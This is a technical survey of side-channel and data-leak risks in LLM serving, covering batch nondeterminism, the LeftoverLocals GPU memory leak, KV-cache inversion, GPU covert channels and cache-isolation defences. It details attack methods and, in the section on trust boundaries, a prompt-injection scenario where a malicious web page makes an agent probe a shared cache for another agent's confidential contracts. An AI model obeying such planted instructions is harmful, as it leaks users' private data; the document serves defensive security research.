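The cause is rounding. Computers keep a fixed number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

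Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that a customer's numerical results vary mainly because the size of the batch changes with how busy the server is. Engineers used to blame the GPU's parallel cores, which may finish in an unpredictable order. However, the GPU routines in a language model's forward pass (called kernels) nearly always add in a fixed order, so a server that runs exactly the same batch twice gets exactly the same numbers. The order changes when the batch size changes. In a large batch, the kernel can give each core a complete sum to work out. In a small one that would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and then adds the partial results.

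The company asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, and 992 responses gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" while eight gave it as "New York City". A difference in the last digits had changed which of two nearly tied tokens the model chose, and all later tokens could then differ too.

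Such differences rarely affect whether an answer is right. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through SGLang under light, moderate and very heavy load. With a Qwen3 model, the wording changed on 790 problems but the final answer changed on only 33, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. The batch can also change whether a model refuses a request. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* reports a 0.16% rate of genuine changes in behaviour, after a review discarded most of the flagged cases as labelling errors.

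Thinking Machines Lab stresses that no information from one request's text leaks into another in this way, since only the size of the batch matters. Xin and colleagues list the factors that determine which kernel an engine uses, such as the number of tokens in the batch and the amount of data the GPUs must exchange. An observer who repeatedly sent the same prompt and compared the answers might therefore estimate the load, even on a service that disguised all its timing. The estimate would be crude, because many batch sizes lead to the same kernel and most tokens have a clear top candidate. Separately, two cooperating sessions could produce such changes deliberately.

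A cache hit can also change the rounding. Suppose an attention kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. A prompt with 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones takes five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, whereas 128 new tokens take four. Even if the stored keys and values are identical to freshly computed ones, the kernel groups the sums differently, which can change the last digits of the output. This might explain why Gu and colleagues saw slightly different numbers in the fast responses from OpenAI's embedding model, though they attributed the difference to lower precision in the cache.

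### Fixing the order, and what it costs

Batch-invariant kernels add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. The version from Thinking Machines Lab uses one configuration of matrix multiplication for all batch sizes, which makes that operation about 20% slower. In attention, it splits each sum into pieces of a fixed size. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 to use four cores, or two of 500 to use two. The batch-invariant kernel always makes three pieces of 256 and one of the remaining 232. It also lays out cached and new tokens together, so a cache hit no longer changes the grouping. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

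Both of the main open engines now include batch-invariant kernels but leave them off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta that operators turn on by setting VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1. It runs on Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware. Xin and colleagues ran vLLM 0.26 in batch-invariant mode, so Sun and Xiao's statement that this version lacks batch-invariant kernels holds only for the default settings. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes an equivalent launch option. FlashInfer, one of the attention libraries SGLang supports, cannot reuse cached prefixes in this mode.

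The main obstacle is speed. In the first test by Thinking Machines Lab, vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally, 55 seconds with the new kernels and 42 seconds after some improvement. More recent measurements of the engines' own modes are no better. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that vLLM's mode more than doubles latency in batches of four, and Xin and colleagues found that the slowdown varied widely under realistic traffic.

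| Measured by | Engine and model | Time relative to the engine's normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| *BlockLock* | vLLM, Qwen3 8B and 14B | more than 2 times |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM, 30B and 70B models on four H100 GPUs | 2.8 to 10.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, the same models | 1.6 to 6.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 | 1.4 to 1.5 times |

The largest figures overstate how much slower the kernels themselves are. They come from tests in which requests arrived faster than the slower mode could serve them, so the queue kept growing. Even so, a provider would need considerably more GPUs for the same traffic. The slowdown also affects customers who don't need reproducible answers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that total output fell by 56% when a single request in the batch needed a reproducible answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.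 The paper suggests this loss is one reason operators mostly keep the feature for debugging and verification.

Recent work suggests that most of the overhead is avoidable. Xin and colleagues point out that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the engine switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, works out in advance which choices to hold constant for a given kind of traffic. Its median latency was 8% to 11% above normal on the two larger models. But choices that suit one kind of traffic can be up to four times slower on another. *BlockLock* instead keeps the shape of the batch constant, with an overhead of 5% to 7%, and *CoRun* (2026) pads batches for the same purpose. DeepSeek wrote its own batch-invariant kernels for its latest model family and describes their overhead as minimal in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

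Even in a mode meant to make output reproducible, one request's sampling settings can change another request's text. Xin and colleagues tested SGLang's reproducible mode using random sampling from a fixed seed. The output stayed the same when every request in the batch used the same sampling method, but it changed in all 20 tests in which one other request used a different method.

Batch-invariant kernels also don't help where the calculation includes the neighbours' data. A kernel that always adds in the same order will still round on a shared quantization scale, and a full expert still can't accept more tokens. Xin and colleagues state this as a condition of their method and note that FP8 models need per-token or static scales. An operator who made the kernels batch-invariant but kept a shared scale could make Quantamination easier, because this would remove the variation in rounding that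 now helps hide the signal.

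## Data left in GPU memory and the LeftoverLocals disclosure

The attacks described so far need only requests to the model. On some GPUs, an observer whose own program shared a GPU with the model could read data the model had left in memory. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* disclosed this leak (CVE-2023-4969) on January 16, 2024. The security company had found that GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear a small working memory between programs, and Google saw the same leak on some Imagination GPUs.

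### What a model's computation leaves in local memory

A GPU has many compute units, each of which runs many threads at once. All the units can reach the GPU's main memory, which holds the model's weights and the KV cache. Each unit also has its own local memory (Nvidia calls it shared memory), which is much smaller and faster. The paper version of *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) reports that the AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop graphics card, has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 5.5 MB in total.

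Programmers use local memory for numbers that a kernel needs repeatedly. To multiply two large matrices, a kernel cuts them into tiles, copies a pair of tiles into local memory, multiplies them and moves on to the next pair. In a language model, one matrix usually holds weights and the other holds activations computed from the user's text. Attention kernels may also use local memory for the KV cache. Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, note that the widely used FlashAttention kernel streams keys and values through local memory. While the model runs, local memory therefore holds numerical fragments of the user's data.

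A kernel receives its share of local memory when it starts, and programming standards do not promise that the contents will survive until the next kernel. A correct program therefore copies its results to main memory and never reads local memory that it has not yet written to. Clearing the leftover data takes time and makes no difference to such a program, so GPU makers had little reason to do it. But if neither the hardware nor the driver clears local memory, a program that reads it before writing to it gets the previous program's data.

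Another program has many chances to read data left in GPU memory while a language model runs. A forward pass is a long series of short kernels. Affected GPUs generally finish one kernel before starting the next, and the next may belong to a different program, so the other program's kernel can run between two of the model's.

### Testing GPUs from seven vendors

Trail of Bits tested for the leak with two small programs. One repeatedly filled local memory with a known marker value, while the other repeatedly copied out whatever it found there. If the marker reliably appeared in the copies, the GPU leaked. Neither program needed special privileges, and the two could belong to different users or run in separate containers, which normally isolate programs on the same machine.

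| Vendor | Devices tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT and RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | leaked |
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (3rd generation), MacBook Air (M2) | leaked |
| Qualcomm | phones with the Snapdragon 835 and Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 | leaked |
| Arm | three devices with Mali GPUs | non-zero values, but not the marker |
| Imagination | a Motorola phone with a PowerVR GE8320 | only zeros |
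| Intel | a NUC mini-computer | only zeros |
| Nvidia | GeForce RTX 4070 | only zeros |

A clean result on one device is weak evidence about a vendor's other products. The tested phone with an Imagination GPU showed no leak, but Google later found one on other Imagination GPUs. Arm examined the non-zero values from its GPU and concluded that they did not come from another program. Nvidia also said that its devices were unaffected, and Intel did not reply.

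### Rebuilding a chatbot's answer

For its demonstration, Trail of Bits ran a chatbot on the RX 7900 XT, using a model with 7 billion parameters and the open-source engine llama.cpp. The attacker was a separate program on the same machine. The disclosure's two best-known figures, 5.5 MB per GPU invocation and 181 MB per query, count how much memory the attacker could copy:

84 compute units × 64 KB = about 5.5 MB each time the attacker's kernel runs
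33 layers × 5.5 MB = about 181 MB for one pass through the model

About half of the 181 MB is model weights, which anyone could download, and the rest is intermediate results, so the figure doesn't measure how much private text leaked. Trail of Bits gives the figure per query, but one pass through the layers produces only one token of the answer.

The attacker could not collect everything, because many of the layers work on matrices of hundreds of megabytes. The attack instead needed three steps:

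1. **Identify the model.** Over one pass, the attacker can copy about 80 MB of weights and compare them with published models. Trail of Bits assumed that finding the match would be straightforward. The attacker then downloads the complete model.
2. **Copy the input to the last layer.** The last layer turns a list of numbers, h, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Sorensen (2024), in a conference talk also called *LeftoverLocals*, gives the sizes for this model. The layer has 32,001 × 4,096 weights, far too many for local memory, but h has only 4,096 numbers and fits completely. The attacker recognised it as a run of numbers of the right length with zeros on either side.
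3. **Finish the calculation.** The attacker multiplies the downloaded weights W by the stolen list, and the scores give the next token of the answer:

scores = W × h

Repeating the last two steps for every token recovers the chatbot's answer, though not the user's prompt.

The copy contained four kinds of error. A token appeared twice if the attacker's kernel ran twice before the model had moved on, and went missing if the kernel ran too late. Mistaking other data for the last layer's input produced a junk token. A slightly damaged list produced a word with a related meaning, such as "Facebook" in a passage that named other technology companies. Trail of Bits describes the copy as high-fidelity and gives an example but no error rate.

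The researchers also made the attack easier by changing the victim's software. The llama.cpp kernel for the last layer kept partial sums in local memory, so they replaced it with a more conventional kernel that stored the whole input. They say a more complicated calculation would have worked with the original kernel, but they did not demonstrate it. The victim also held only one conversation. On a server that decodes 50 requests at once, the last layer would receive 50 of these inputs, one per request. They would not fit in one compute unit's local memory, so the attacker would have to piece them together from tiles.

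### The vendors' fixes

The remedy is to clear local memory after each kernel, before any other kernel can run. AMD's open-source Linux driver, Mesa, already cleared it, but with a separate kernel that was queued, so an attacker's kernel could run between the model's kernel and the clearing one. Application developers could add clearing instructions to their own kernels, but those kernels are often deep inside libraries, and a compiler may delete the instructions because nothing later in the program uses the cleared memory.

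Imagination sent its customers a fix in December 2023, before the disclosure. Qualcomm issued a firmware update that covered some devices, and Trail of Bits warned that others might still leak. Apple fixed the problem in its A17 and M3 chips. When Trail of Bits repeated its tests in January 2024, the iPad Air no longer leaked, but the M2 MacBook Air still did. Sorensen still listed the M2 as unfixed in his talk later that year.

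AMD's fixes took longer. According to *GPU Memory Leaks*, an AMD security bulletin last revised in July 2025, the company began releasing updated drivers in May 2024. The Windows driver for the card used in the demonstration followed in June 2025, 17 months after the disclosure, and AMD planned to release drivers for several older series in October 2025.

The new driver adds an operating mode that stops the leak, but an administrator has to turn it on. In this mode, programs take turns on the GPU instead of running side by side. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* explains that the driver clears local memory and registers (the compute units' fastest storage) between programs. The clearing finishes before any new task starts, which closes the gap that Mesa left. On GPUs that support partitions, administrators can turn the mode on for each partition separately. They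 can also leave it off and clear the memory at chosen moments, such as when a user logs out.

AMD gives no percentage for the slowdown, but expects it to depend on how many programs would otherwise have run in parallel, with a smaller penalty for the clearing itself. Linux kernel documentation's *Ring Buffer* calls the performance impact "significant", because only one job at a time can submit commands. The slowdown should be small on a GPU that runs only one inference server and larger on a machine that several people use at once, which is also the kind of machine that most needs the protection.

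### Who can run code on the same GPU

The attacker needs access to the GPU's programming interface, according to CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure. The attacker's program must also run on the same GPU while the victim is using it. Shared workstations and university servers often meet both conditions, as do personal computers, where any installed application may be able to use the GPU.

Phones were harder to attack because, in most cases, the researchers could not get a background app to use the GPU while another app was in the foreground. They had to run the two apps side by side or switch quickly between them. Web pages appeared unable to read leftover data, because the browser interface WebGPU clears local memory before giving pages access to it.

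In the cloud, the risk depends on how the provider divides its GPUs. Sorensen said in 2024 that Amazon and Microsoft did not let several customers share a GPU, and that high-end Nvidia and AMD GPUs could be physically partitioned between virtual machines. Trail of Bits expected this partitioning to prevent the leak. But AMD's bulletin lists separate fixes for leaks between virtual machines on its MI210 and MI300X data-centre GPUs, which suggests that partitioning alone did not protect every product.

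Someone who only sends text to a model API does not meet the precondition. The provider chooses every kernel that runs on its GPUs. A prompt supplies numbers for those kernels to process, but it cannot add an instruction to copy out leftover memory.

Customers' requests share one program inside the serving engine, and freed KV blocks keep their contents. The attention kernel uses a table to find which blocks belong to which request, and this keeps the requests separate. To show what happens if the table is wrong, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, used a known flaw in vLLM to take over the engine and make it return the first request's blocks for every request. When two users then introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, the model greeted both as Alice.

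An ordinary customer cannot do this without breaking into the server, but a software bug could have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues note that a caching bug in 2023 showed some ChatGPT users the titles and histories of other people's chats. Their system uses a separate, trusted program to track who owns each region of GPU memory, and it lowers throughput by 4% to 10.7%.

### Leftovers in other kinds of memory

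Researchers had found similar leaks on Nvidia hardware a decade earlier. *CUDA Leaks* (2013) describes an experiment in which one program stored data in the GPU's main memory and then released the memory. A second program recovered all of the data if it requested the same amount of memory, and only part of it if it requested a different amount. Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect that this kind of research is why they found no leak on Nvidia's GPUs. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) lists further cases, including an Intel integrated GPU that did not clear its registers or shared memory when it switched between programs.

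Clearing GPU memory does not remove copies of the prompt stored elsewhere. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) put a random identifier in each prompt they sent to a model server on a personal computer, then searched the server's main memory after it had answered. They found the prompts as readable text, even when the GPU had done the computation. Erasing the known copies removed some of this text but not all of it. They assumed the attacker was a program running under the same user account as the server, such as a browser extension or an editor plug-in.

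### Recovering a prompt from its keys and values

Stored keys and values can reveal a prompt almost as completely as the text itself. Providers often keep this data unencrypted because encrypting many gigabytes would slow the service. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) considered an observer, such as a cloud operator, who can read the stored data and has the model's weights. They tested three attacks on 1,000 real chatbot conversations, using models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

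The simplest attack is algebra. In the first layer, the model computes a token's value vector v by multiplying the vector x that represents the token by a weight matrix W, and the observer can reverse this:

v = x × W, so x = v × W⁻¹

This works only if W has an inverse. Many recent models save memory by using a W that shortens the vector, so many different x give the same v. In deeper layers, x also contains information from the rest of the prompt and no longer identifies a single token.

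In a more general attack, the observer guesses the text one token at a time. They run their own copy of the model on the text recovered so far plus a candidate token, then compare the resulting keys with the stored ones. The correct candidate's keys are much closer to the stored keys than those of the other candidates. Quantamination uses the same kind of offline comparison, but with only a faint trace of each token instead of the complete keys.

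Luo and colleagues scored the recovered text with ROUGE-L, which is 1 when the words and their order are identical. They tried the first, middle and last layers separately.

| Weights the observer has | Calibrated on known prompts? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| the exact model (five models) | yes | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| the exact model (five models) | no | 0.36 to 0.84 |
| the public model from which the target was fine-tuned | yes | 0.87 first layer, 0.12 middle, 0.48 last |
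| a separately trained model | yes | 0.05 or less |

The observer calibrates the attack by feeding known prompts to the model and measuring how close a correct guess usually comes. Data from a single layer is enough, and on the smallest model the attack took about two seconds per layer. The last row means that a thief who takes only the stored data learns little if the weights are secret, but this secrecy offers no protection from the provider or anyone else who has both the data and the weights.

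In the third attack, the observer loads the stolen data into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content". This recovered less of the wording, with an average score of 0.42, but often revealed the conversation's topic. Ibrahim and colleagues found an even simpler attack on llama.cpp, in which one logged-in client restored another's saved conversation in all 200 trials.

Luo and colleagues propose a defence, KV-Cloak, which multiplies the keys and values by secret matrices and shuffles the tokens within each block. The shuffling does not affect the answer, because the keys already encode each token's position and attention sums over the tokens, so their order does not matter. KV-Cloak reduced the recovered text to noise, and in most tests it added less than 1% to the response time.

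### Contention between programs on a GPU

Even if no data remains in memory, programs that share hardware can slow each other down, and two cooperating programs can use the slowdown as a covert channel. Han and Talbot built one between programs sharing an Nvidia GPU through the Multi-Process Service. Nearly every instruction that reads memory passes through the compute unit's load/store unit. To send a 1, the sender issues reads that occupy this unit for as long as possible, and to send a 0 it does nothing. The receiver times its own reads to detect the slowdown. Both programs use the GPU's clock to agree on when each bit begins.

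On an H100, this channel carried 44 megabits per second with under 1% of bits wrong. That total came from 132 compute units, each with its own sender and receiver carrying about a third of a megabit per second. Through the same contention, one group of 32 threads made another program's matrix multiplication up to 563 times slower on the H100. Multi-Instance GPU prevents this slowdown by giving each tenant separate compute units.

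*PAGE404* found channels that cross Multi-Instance GPU partitions on Nvidia's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU. The GPU counts how often programs read each region of the processor's memory, and after 256 reads the driver moves the data to the GPU. All partitions share a limited set of these counters. The receiver reads a page almost 256 times and pauses. To send a 1, the sender reads enough other pages to take over the receiver's counter. To send a 0, it does nothing. The receiver then makes the last few reads. The bit is 0 if the page moves and 1 if it doesn't.

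Programs on different GPUs in one machine can also signal to each other. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) used a GPU's cache for this, while *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) and *NVBleed* (2025) used congestion on NVLink, the connection between Nvidia GPUs.

| Source | What the two programs share | Bits per second | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spy in the GPU-box* | one GPU's cache, used from two GPUs | 32 million | 1.3% |
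| *Beyond the Bridge* | NVLink | 45,500 | 3.2% |
| *NVBleed* | NVLink, on a Google Cloud machine | 70,590 | 4.8% |
| Han and Talbot | compute units of one H100 | 44 million | under 1% |
| *PAGE404* | counters shared across partitions | 8,500 | 1.5% |
| *PAGE404* | the driver, through delays in moving pages | 8,100 | 4% |

The last channel worked in only about half of the runs, because the sender could not control the delays precisely. Even so, 8,000 bits per second is about a thousand characters of plain text per second.

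The delays in moving pages also let an observer in one partition identify which of 20 language models was running in another, with up to 94% accuracy and without that program's cooperation. Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained the classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's. The cross-provider test relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, which a long-running server produces only once. The observer's estimate of the combined length of prompt and answer, described earlier, was off by 4.6 tokens on average.

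Nvidia acknowledged the findings but told the researchers it does not consider them a security issue, because the side channel reveals only coarse information and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attacks do not require a shared NVLink. Nvidia's description of the side channel as coarse is fair, since the observer learned a model's identity and the length of its text but none of the words. That description does not apply to the covert channel, where the sender can transmit any message.

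## Separating caches by account, session or content

A provider can stop customers from testing for each other's text by giving them separate caches. This doesn't require separate memory. The engine only has to include an extra value, the cache salt, when it computes the key of the first block:

k₁ = H(salt, tokens 1–16)
k₂ = H(k₁, tokens 17–32)
k₃ = H(k₂, tokens 33–48)

Only k₁ includes the salt directly, but k₂ depends on k₁ and k₃ on k₂, so two identical prompts with different salts share no keys. The second prompt misses the cache at the first block, and the engine computes and stores every block again.

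*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou et al., 2026) reports that vLLM added salts after the disclosure of CVE-2025-46570, a timing leak from its shared cache. The salt is an optional field in each vLLM request, and the operator's gateway has to fill it in. SGLang also accepts a salt for each request. W&B, which hosts open models, lets its customers set the salt, and Fireworks customers set the isolation keys on their dedicated deployments.

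A salt protects a customer's cache only from people who cannot send the same salt. If customers can choose any salt and nothing else separates their caches, an attacker who guesses that a hospital uses its own name as its salt can probe the hospital's cache. The salt therefore has to be hard to guess, or the gateway has to combine it with the account's identity.

### What a salt hides

When two accounts have different salts, a probe from one misses whether or not the other has sent the guessed text. The probe's response time, token count and bill are the same in both cases. Listeners also learn nothing about the text, because the probe skips no work and so doesn't shorten the wait for requests behind it. Sun and Xiao conclude in *Where the Savings Go* that account salts leak nothing about a cached text unless the victim's behaviour reveals it. For example, if one text leads to a longer answer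 than another, that answer occupies the batch for more steps, and other customers may notice this whatever the salts are.

Salts change only how the engine looks up stored blocks. Customers still share a queue, so one can detect another's long prompt where load is visible. Their requests also run in the same batches, where a shared quantization scale or an expert that has reached capacity can leak information between them. The engine still leaves old blocks in GPU memory, and a program that can read that memory doesn't need the salt.

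Other caches need their own separation. A semantic cache does not use the block keys, so salting them does not separate its entries. Some deployments also keep KV data in a storage layer that several engines share. Sun and Xiao note that if this layer's keys omit the salt, an attacker can again detect cache hits from a probe's response time.

### Where the boundary belongs

Commercial providers separate caches by account or by part of an account. This assumes that anyone who can send requests within that boundary may learn about the other requests sent there. Sun and Xiao reject that assumption in *Isonomy*. An API key lets its holder send requests and charge them to the account. Under the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires, the key should not also let its holder learn what else the account has sent.

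Separating caches by session rather than by account hardly matters when one person writes every request and is the only one to read the answers. But an agent sends requests that nobody reviews, and it can send what it learns over the network or write it to a file. Suppose one agent handles a company's confidential contracts while another reads web pages under the same account. A malicious page could contain instructions that make the second agent probe the cache for text from the contracts. Someone with a stolen API key could probe the cache in the same way, as could a customer of a relay that pools its users in one account.

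Sun and Xiao tested such an attack on two vLLM instances. A victim sent a prompt with one of eight known openings, each 7,168 tokens long. An attacker in the same account probed each opening once and picked the one whose first token arrived soonest. With a separate cache for each account, the attacker picked the right opening in 28% of trials, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The attacker did equally well when all accounts shared one cache, so account salts gave no measurable protection against an attacker in the same account. A probe from a different account detected nothing.

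An attacker who is wrong 72% of the time may still be dangerous. This one used only the probes' response times, which other traffic had made noisy. An attacker inside the account may not need timing at all, because the large providers report how many of a request's tokens came from the cache.

The argument against smaller trust domains is their cost. When prompt processing limits a server, its throughput depends on how many prompt tokens it still has to compute. Compared with sharing among all accounts, a server with salts therefore keeps roughly this fraction of its throughput:

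fraction kept = (1 − share of tokens cached with full sharing) / (1 − share of tokens cached with salts)

Sun and Xiao measured the overhead of account salts on two workloads. In the first, most requests continued a conversation. They built the second to contain more documents shared by several accounts.

| Workload | Tokens from the cache, full sharing | Tokens from the cache, account salts | Throughput kept, by the formula | Throughput kept, measured |
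|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly conversations | 61.8% | 59.7% | 0.95 | 0.945 |
| More shared documents | 56.8% | 46.1% | 0.80 | 0.802 |

Separating caches by account reduces throughput by about 5% for a provider whose customers mostly continue their own conversations, and can reduce it by 20% for one whose customers use the same documents. In the second case, requests also began to queue at 70% of the traffic that a fully shared cache could handle.

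A fresh salt for every request reduces throughput far more, because it removes all reuse. The formula gives relative throughputs of 0.38 and 0.43 for the two workloads, which agrees with the measurements in *Isonomy*. The loss from a salt for each conversation would fall in between. In the first workload, 89% of the reusable tokens came from the same conversation, so such salts would keep about 85% of the throughput. That figure is calculated, not measured, and the loss would be larger where conversations share more text.

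Giving each user a separate cache slows larger models more. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that it lengthened the time to first token by 2% to 9% for a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8% to 39% for one with 70 billion.

Separating caches can multiply the bill for a customer who runs many agents. Suppose ten agents start with the same 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions. At the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, writing that text to the cache costs 10 cents and reading it costs 0.4 cents. If the agents share a cache, the first writes the text and the other nine read it, for a total of 13.6 cents. The total rises to one dollar if each agent has to write the text to its own cache.

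Sun and Xiao's two papers suggest different defaults. *Where the Savings Go* recommends one salt per trust domain, with keys supplied by the software that knows about the teams, users or sessions inside an account. *Isonomy* isolates every request by default and lets requests in the same account share cache entries by joining a named group. The second default is safer when someone forgets to set the key, but it is practical only because Isonomy keeps one shared cache and hides the hits instead of isolating requests with salts. With either default, the key should come from software that the agent cannot control, because an agent that could choose its own key might join another agent's cache.

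### Sharing only text that looks harmless

Several designs try to recover some of the lost reuse by letting accounts share part of the cached text. Sun and Xiao prove that any speed-up a customer can notice is also a signal, so these designs cannot hide that someone has used the shared part. How much privacy they offer depends on which text they share.

The simplest content to share is a fixed template. KVGov, the system Addagada proposed in *Governing the KV Cache*, can add the salt where a request departs from the template instead of at the first block, so all customers share the template's blocks but nothing after them. An attacker can still learn that someone has recently used a particular template, which matters if the template is secret.

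SafeKV, the system built by Chu and colleagues, tries to find other text that is safe to share. It labels each new block as private and records which user created it. Only that user can reuse the block until a background check judges it harmless, after which everyone can. The check has three stages:

1. Fixed rules look for patterns such as email addresses and identity numbers.
2. A language model with 1 billion parameters reads what the rules did not catch.
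3. If the small model is unsure, the large model that serves the customers decides, with the recent conversation as context.

Sensitive text becomes shareable only if every stage misses it:

probability of a leak = α₁ × α₂ × α₃

Here α₁ is the fraction of sensitive blocks that the rules miss, and α₂ and α₃ are the fractions that the second and third stages miss among those that earlier stages missed. The rules alone classified only 37% to 39% of test prompts correctly, and the small model about 97%. On longer prompts with more context, the small model's accuracy fell to about 50%, while a strong serving model such as DeepSeek-R1 stayed above 90%. But a block goes to the serving model only if the small model's confidence is low. If the small model misclassifies a block with high confidence, the third stage never runs, so α₃ is effectively 1 for that block.

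In multi-turn conversations, the time to first token was 50% longer with separate user caches than with full sharing on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and 118% longer on DeepSeek-R1. SafeKV reduced these increases to 12% and 34%. Its throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of separate caches. But when all users had the same system prompt of about 8,000 tokens, sharing only that prompt was slightly faster than SafeKV and needed no classifier.

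Chu and colleagues report that SafeKV stopped more than 94% of attempts to detect sensitive text. Pennas and colleagues rebuilt the system from its description and found that it missed about 3% of prompts with secrets. Many of the missed prompts, such as a message from someone who works in the only bakery in a city or who collects insulin every week, contained no obvious identifier.

SafeKV also has a monitor that can make a shared block private again, based on the number of different users who reused the block divided by the number of times they reused it. The paper describes the trigger in two opposite ways. In one place, the monitor reacts when a block with few users suddenly attracts many, and in another, it reacts when a few users reuse a block repeatedly. An attacker could avoid the first trigger by probing from one account and the second by spreading probes over many accounts. Either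 way, the monitor reacts only after a probe has received its answer, which may already give the attacker enough information.

SafeKV classifies whole blocks as private or shareable, and every block after a private one must also stay private. Each block's key depends on all the earlier text, so a cache hit on a shared block that follows a secret name would also confirm the name. A single name near the start of a prompt can therefore prevent the reuse of thousands of harmless tokens. In a set of prompts built from retrieved web passages, *CachePrune* found that the users' own words made up only 8.8% of the text, and that a standard detector flagged 0.2% of the text as sensitive.

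CachePrune drops the requirement that prompts match from the first token. It splits each prompt at its sensitive tokens, and other users can reuse the cached pieces between those tokens wherever the same text appears. Each piece must be at least 128 tokens long and depend more on its own text than on what came before. When a piece appears in a new prompt, the engine recomputes the 25% of its tokens that depend most on the earlier text. Operators can use patterns or a classifier to identify sensitive text. The strictest setting treats everything the user wrote as sensitive.

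| Test set | Share of tokens reused | Time to first token with CachePrune | Time with no sharing | Answer quality, CachePrune / no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about research papers | 83% | 273 ms | 797 ms | 0.28 / 0.30 |
| Questions about stories | 56% | 705 ms | 1,675 ms | 0.23 / 0.25 |
| Meeting summaries | 95% | 342 ms | 1,554 ms | 0.24 / 0.24 |

These results are weak evidence of what a provider would gain by replacing account salts with CachePrune, because the comparison system allowed no reuse at all, even between requests from the same customer. The researchers also ran each prompt first with its sensitive words replaced and then in its original form, so the second run repeated nearly all of the text. On three collections of real conversations, with the privacy filter switched off, CachePrune reused 31% to 50% of the tokens.

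In the privacy test, a simulated attacker recovered none of the tokens that CachePrune had marked as sensitive, because the design never lets other users reuse those tokens. This result does not show that the detector marks every token it should, and when the researchers deliberately made it miss some sensitive tokens, the attacker recovered more of them. The attacker could also guess some secrets from the surrounding text. It got 2.2% of sensitive tokens exactly right on average, and in another form of the test, 6.4% were counted as close in meaning.

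Even the strictest setting shares retrieved documents. A medical database might contain only public articles, but the article retrieved for a user can reveal that user's illness. Sun and Xiao's listeners could usually tell which passage a system had retrieved. CachePrune's threat model covers only the detection of reuse. It leaves out the effect that *HijackKV* describes, where the text before a passage in one user's prompt influences another user's answer.

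### Stopping reuse after a second user appears

CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, records who created each cached block and detects when other users reuse it, without judging the text itself. When a second user's prompt matches the beginning of the first user's and then diverges, the system flags the last block the two prompts share. After that, a user can continue past the flag only into blocks they created themselves.

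Suppose a template fills two blocks and a private name comes next:

| Request, in order | Blocks it reuses | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 sends the template and "Alice" | none | user 1 owns all the blocks |
| User 2 sends the template and "Bob" | the two template blocks | a flag on the second template block; user 2 owns the block with "Bob" |
| User 1 repeats the first prompt | all of them | nothing new |
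| User 3 sends the template and guesses "Alice" | the two template blocks | user 3 gets a separate copy of the rest |

User 3 guessed correctly but cannot tell, because a wrong guess would also have reused exactly two blocks. Without user 2's request, there would have been no flag, and user 3 would have got a hit on "Alice". If user 3 had then guessed wrong, their own request would have set the flag, so an attacker gets at most one useful guess at each secret, however many accounts they have. This largely defeats attacks that recover a prompt one token at a time.

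The researchers acknowledge this first-guess gap and another for secrets in the first block, which has no earlier block to flag. In four collections of prompts, a language model guessed the secret on its first attempt in an average of 3.2% of cases, and at most 1.4% of prompts had a secret in the first block. These figures apply to an attacker who has to guess unknown words, whereas one who only wants to confirm that a known document is in the cache needs just one guess.

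Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency with CacheSolidarity than with separate caches for each user. The gain depends on how much text different users share. In one of the study's five artificial workloads, users never repeated their own text, so separate caches could not produce any hits. Averaged over all five, CacheSolidarity stayed within 5% to 10% of full sharing. It also beat the researchers' version of SafeKV, but in most of those tests SafeKV's classifier ran on the same GPU as the main model. When the classifier had its own GPU, the two systems performed similarly.

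Sun and Xiao ran CacheSolidarity's public code for *Where the Savings Go*, after fixing a bug that left old flags on blocks the engine had reused for other text. Their listeners detected the first hit between accounts with an advantage of 0.98, which confirms the gap the designers describe. They also found that the flags themselves reveal what a victim sent, a leak the designers do not mention.

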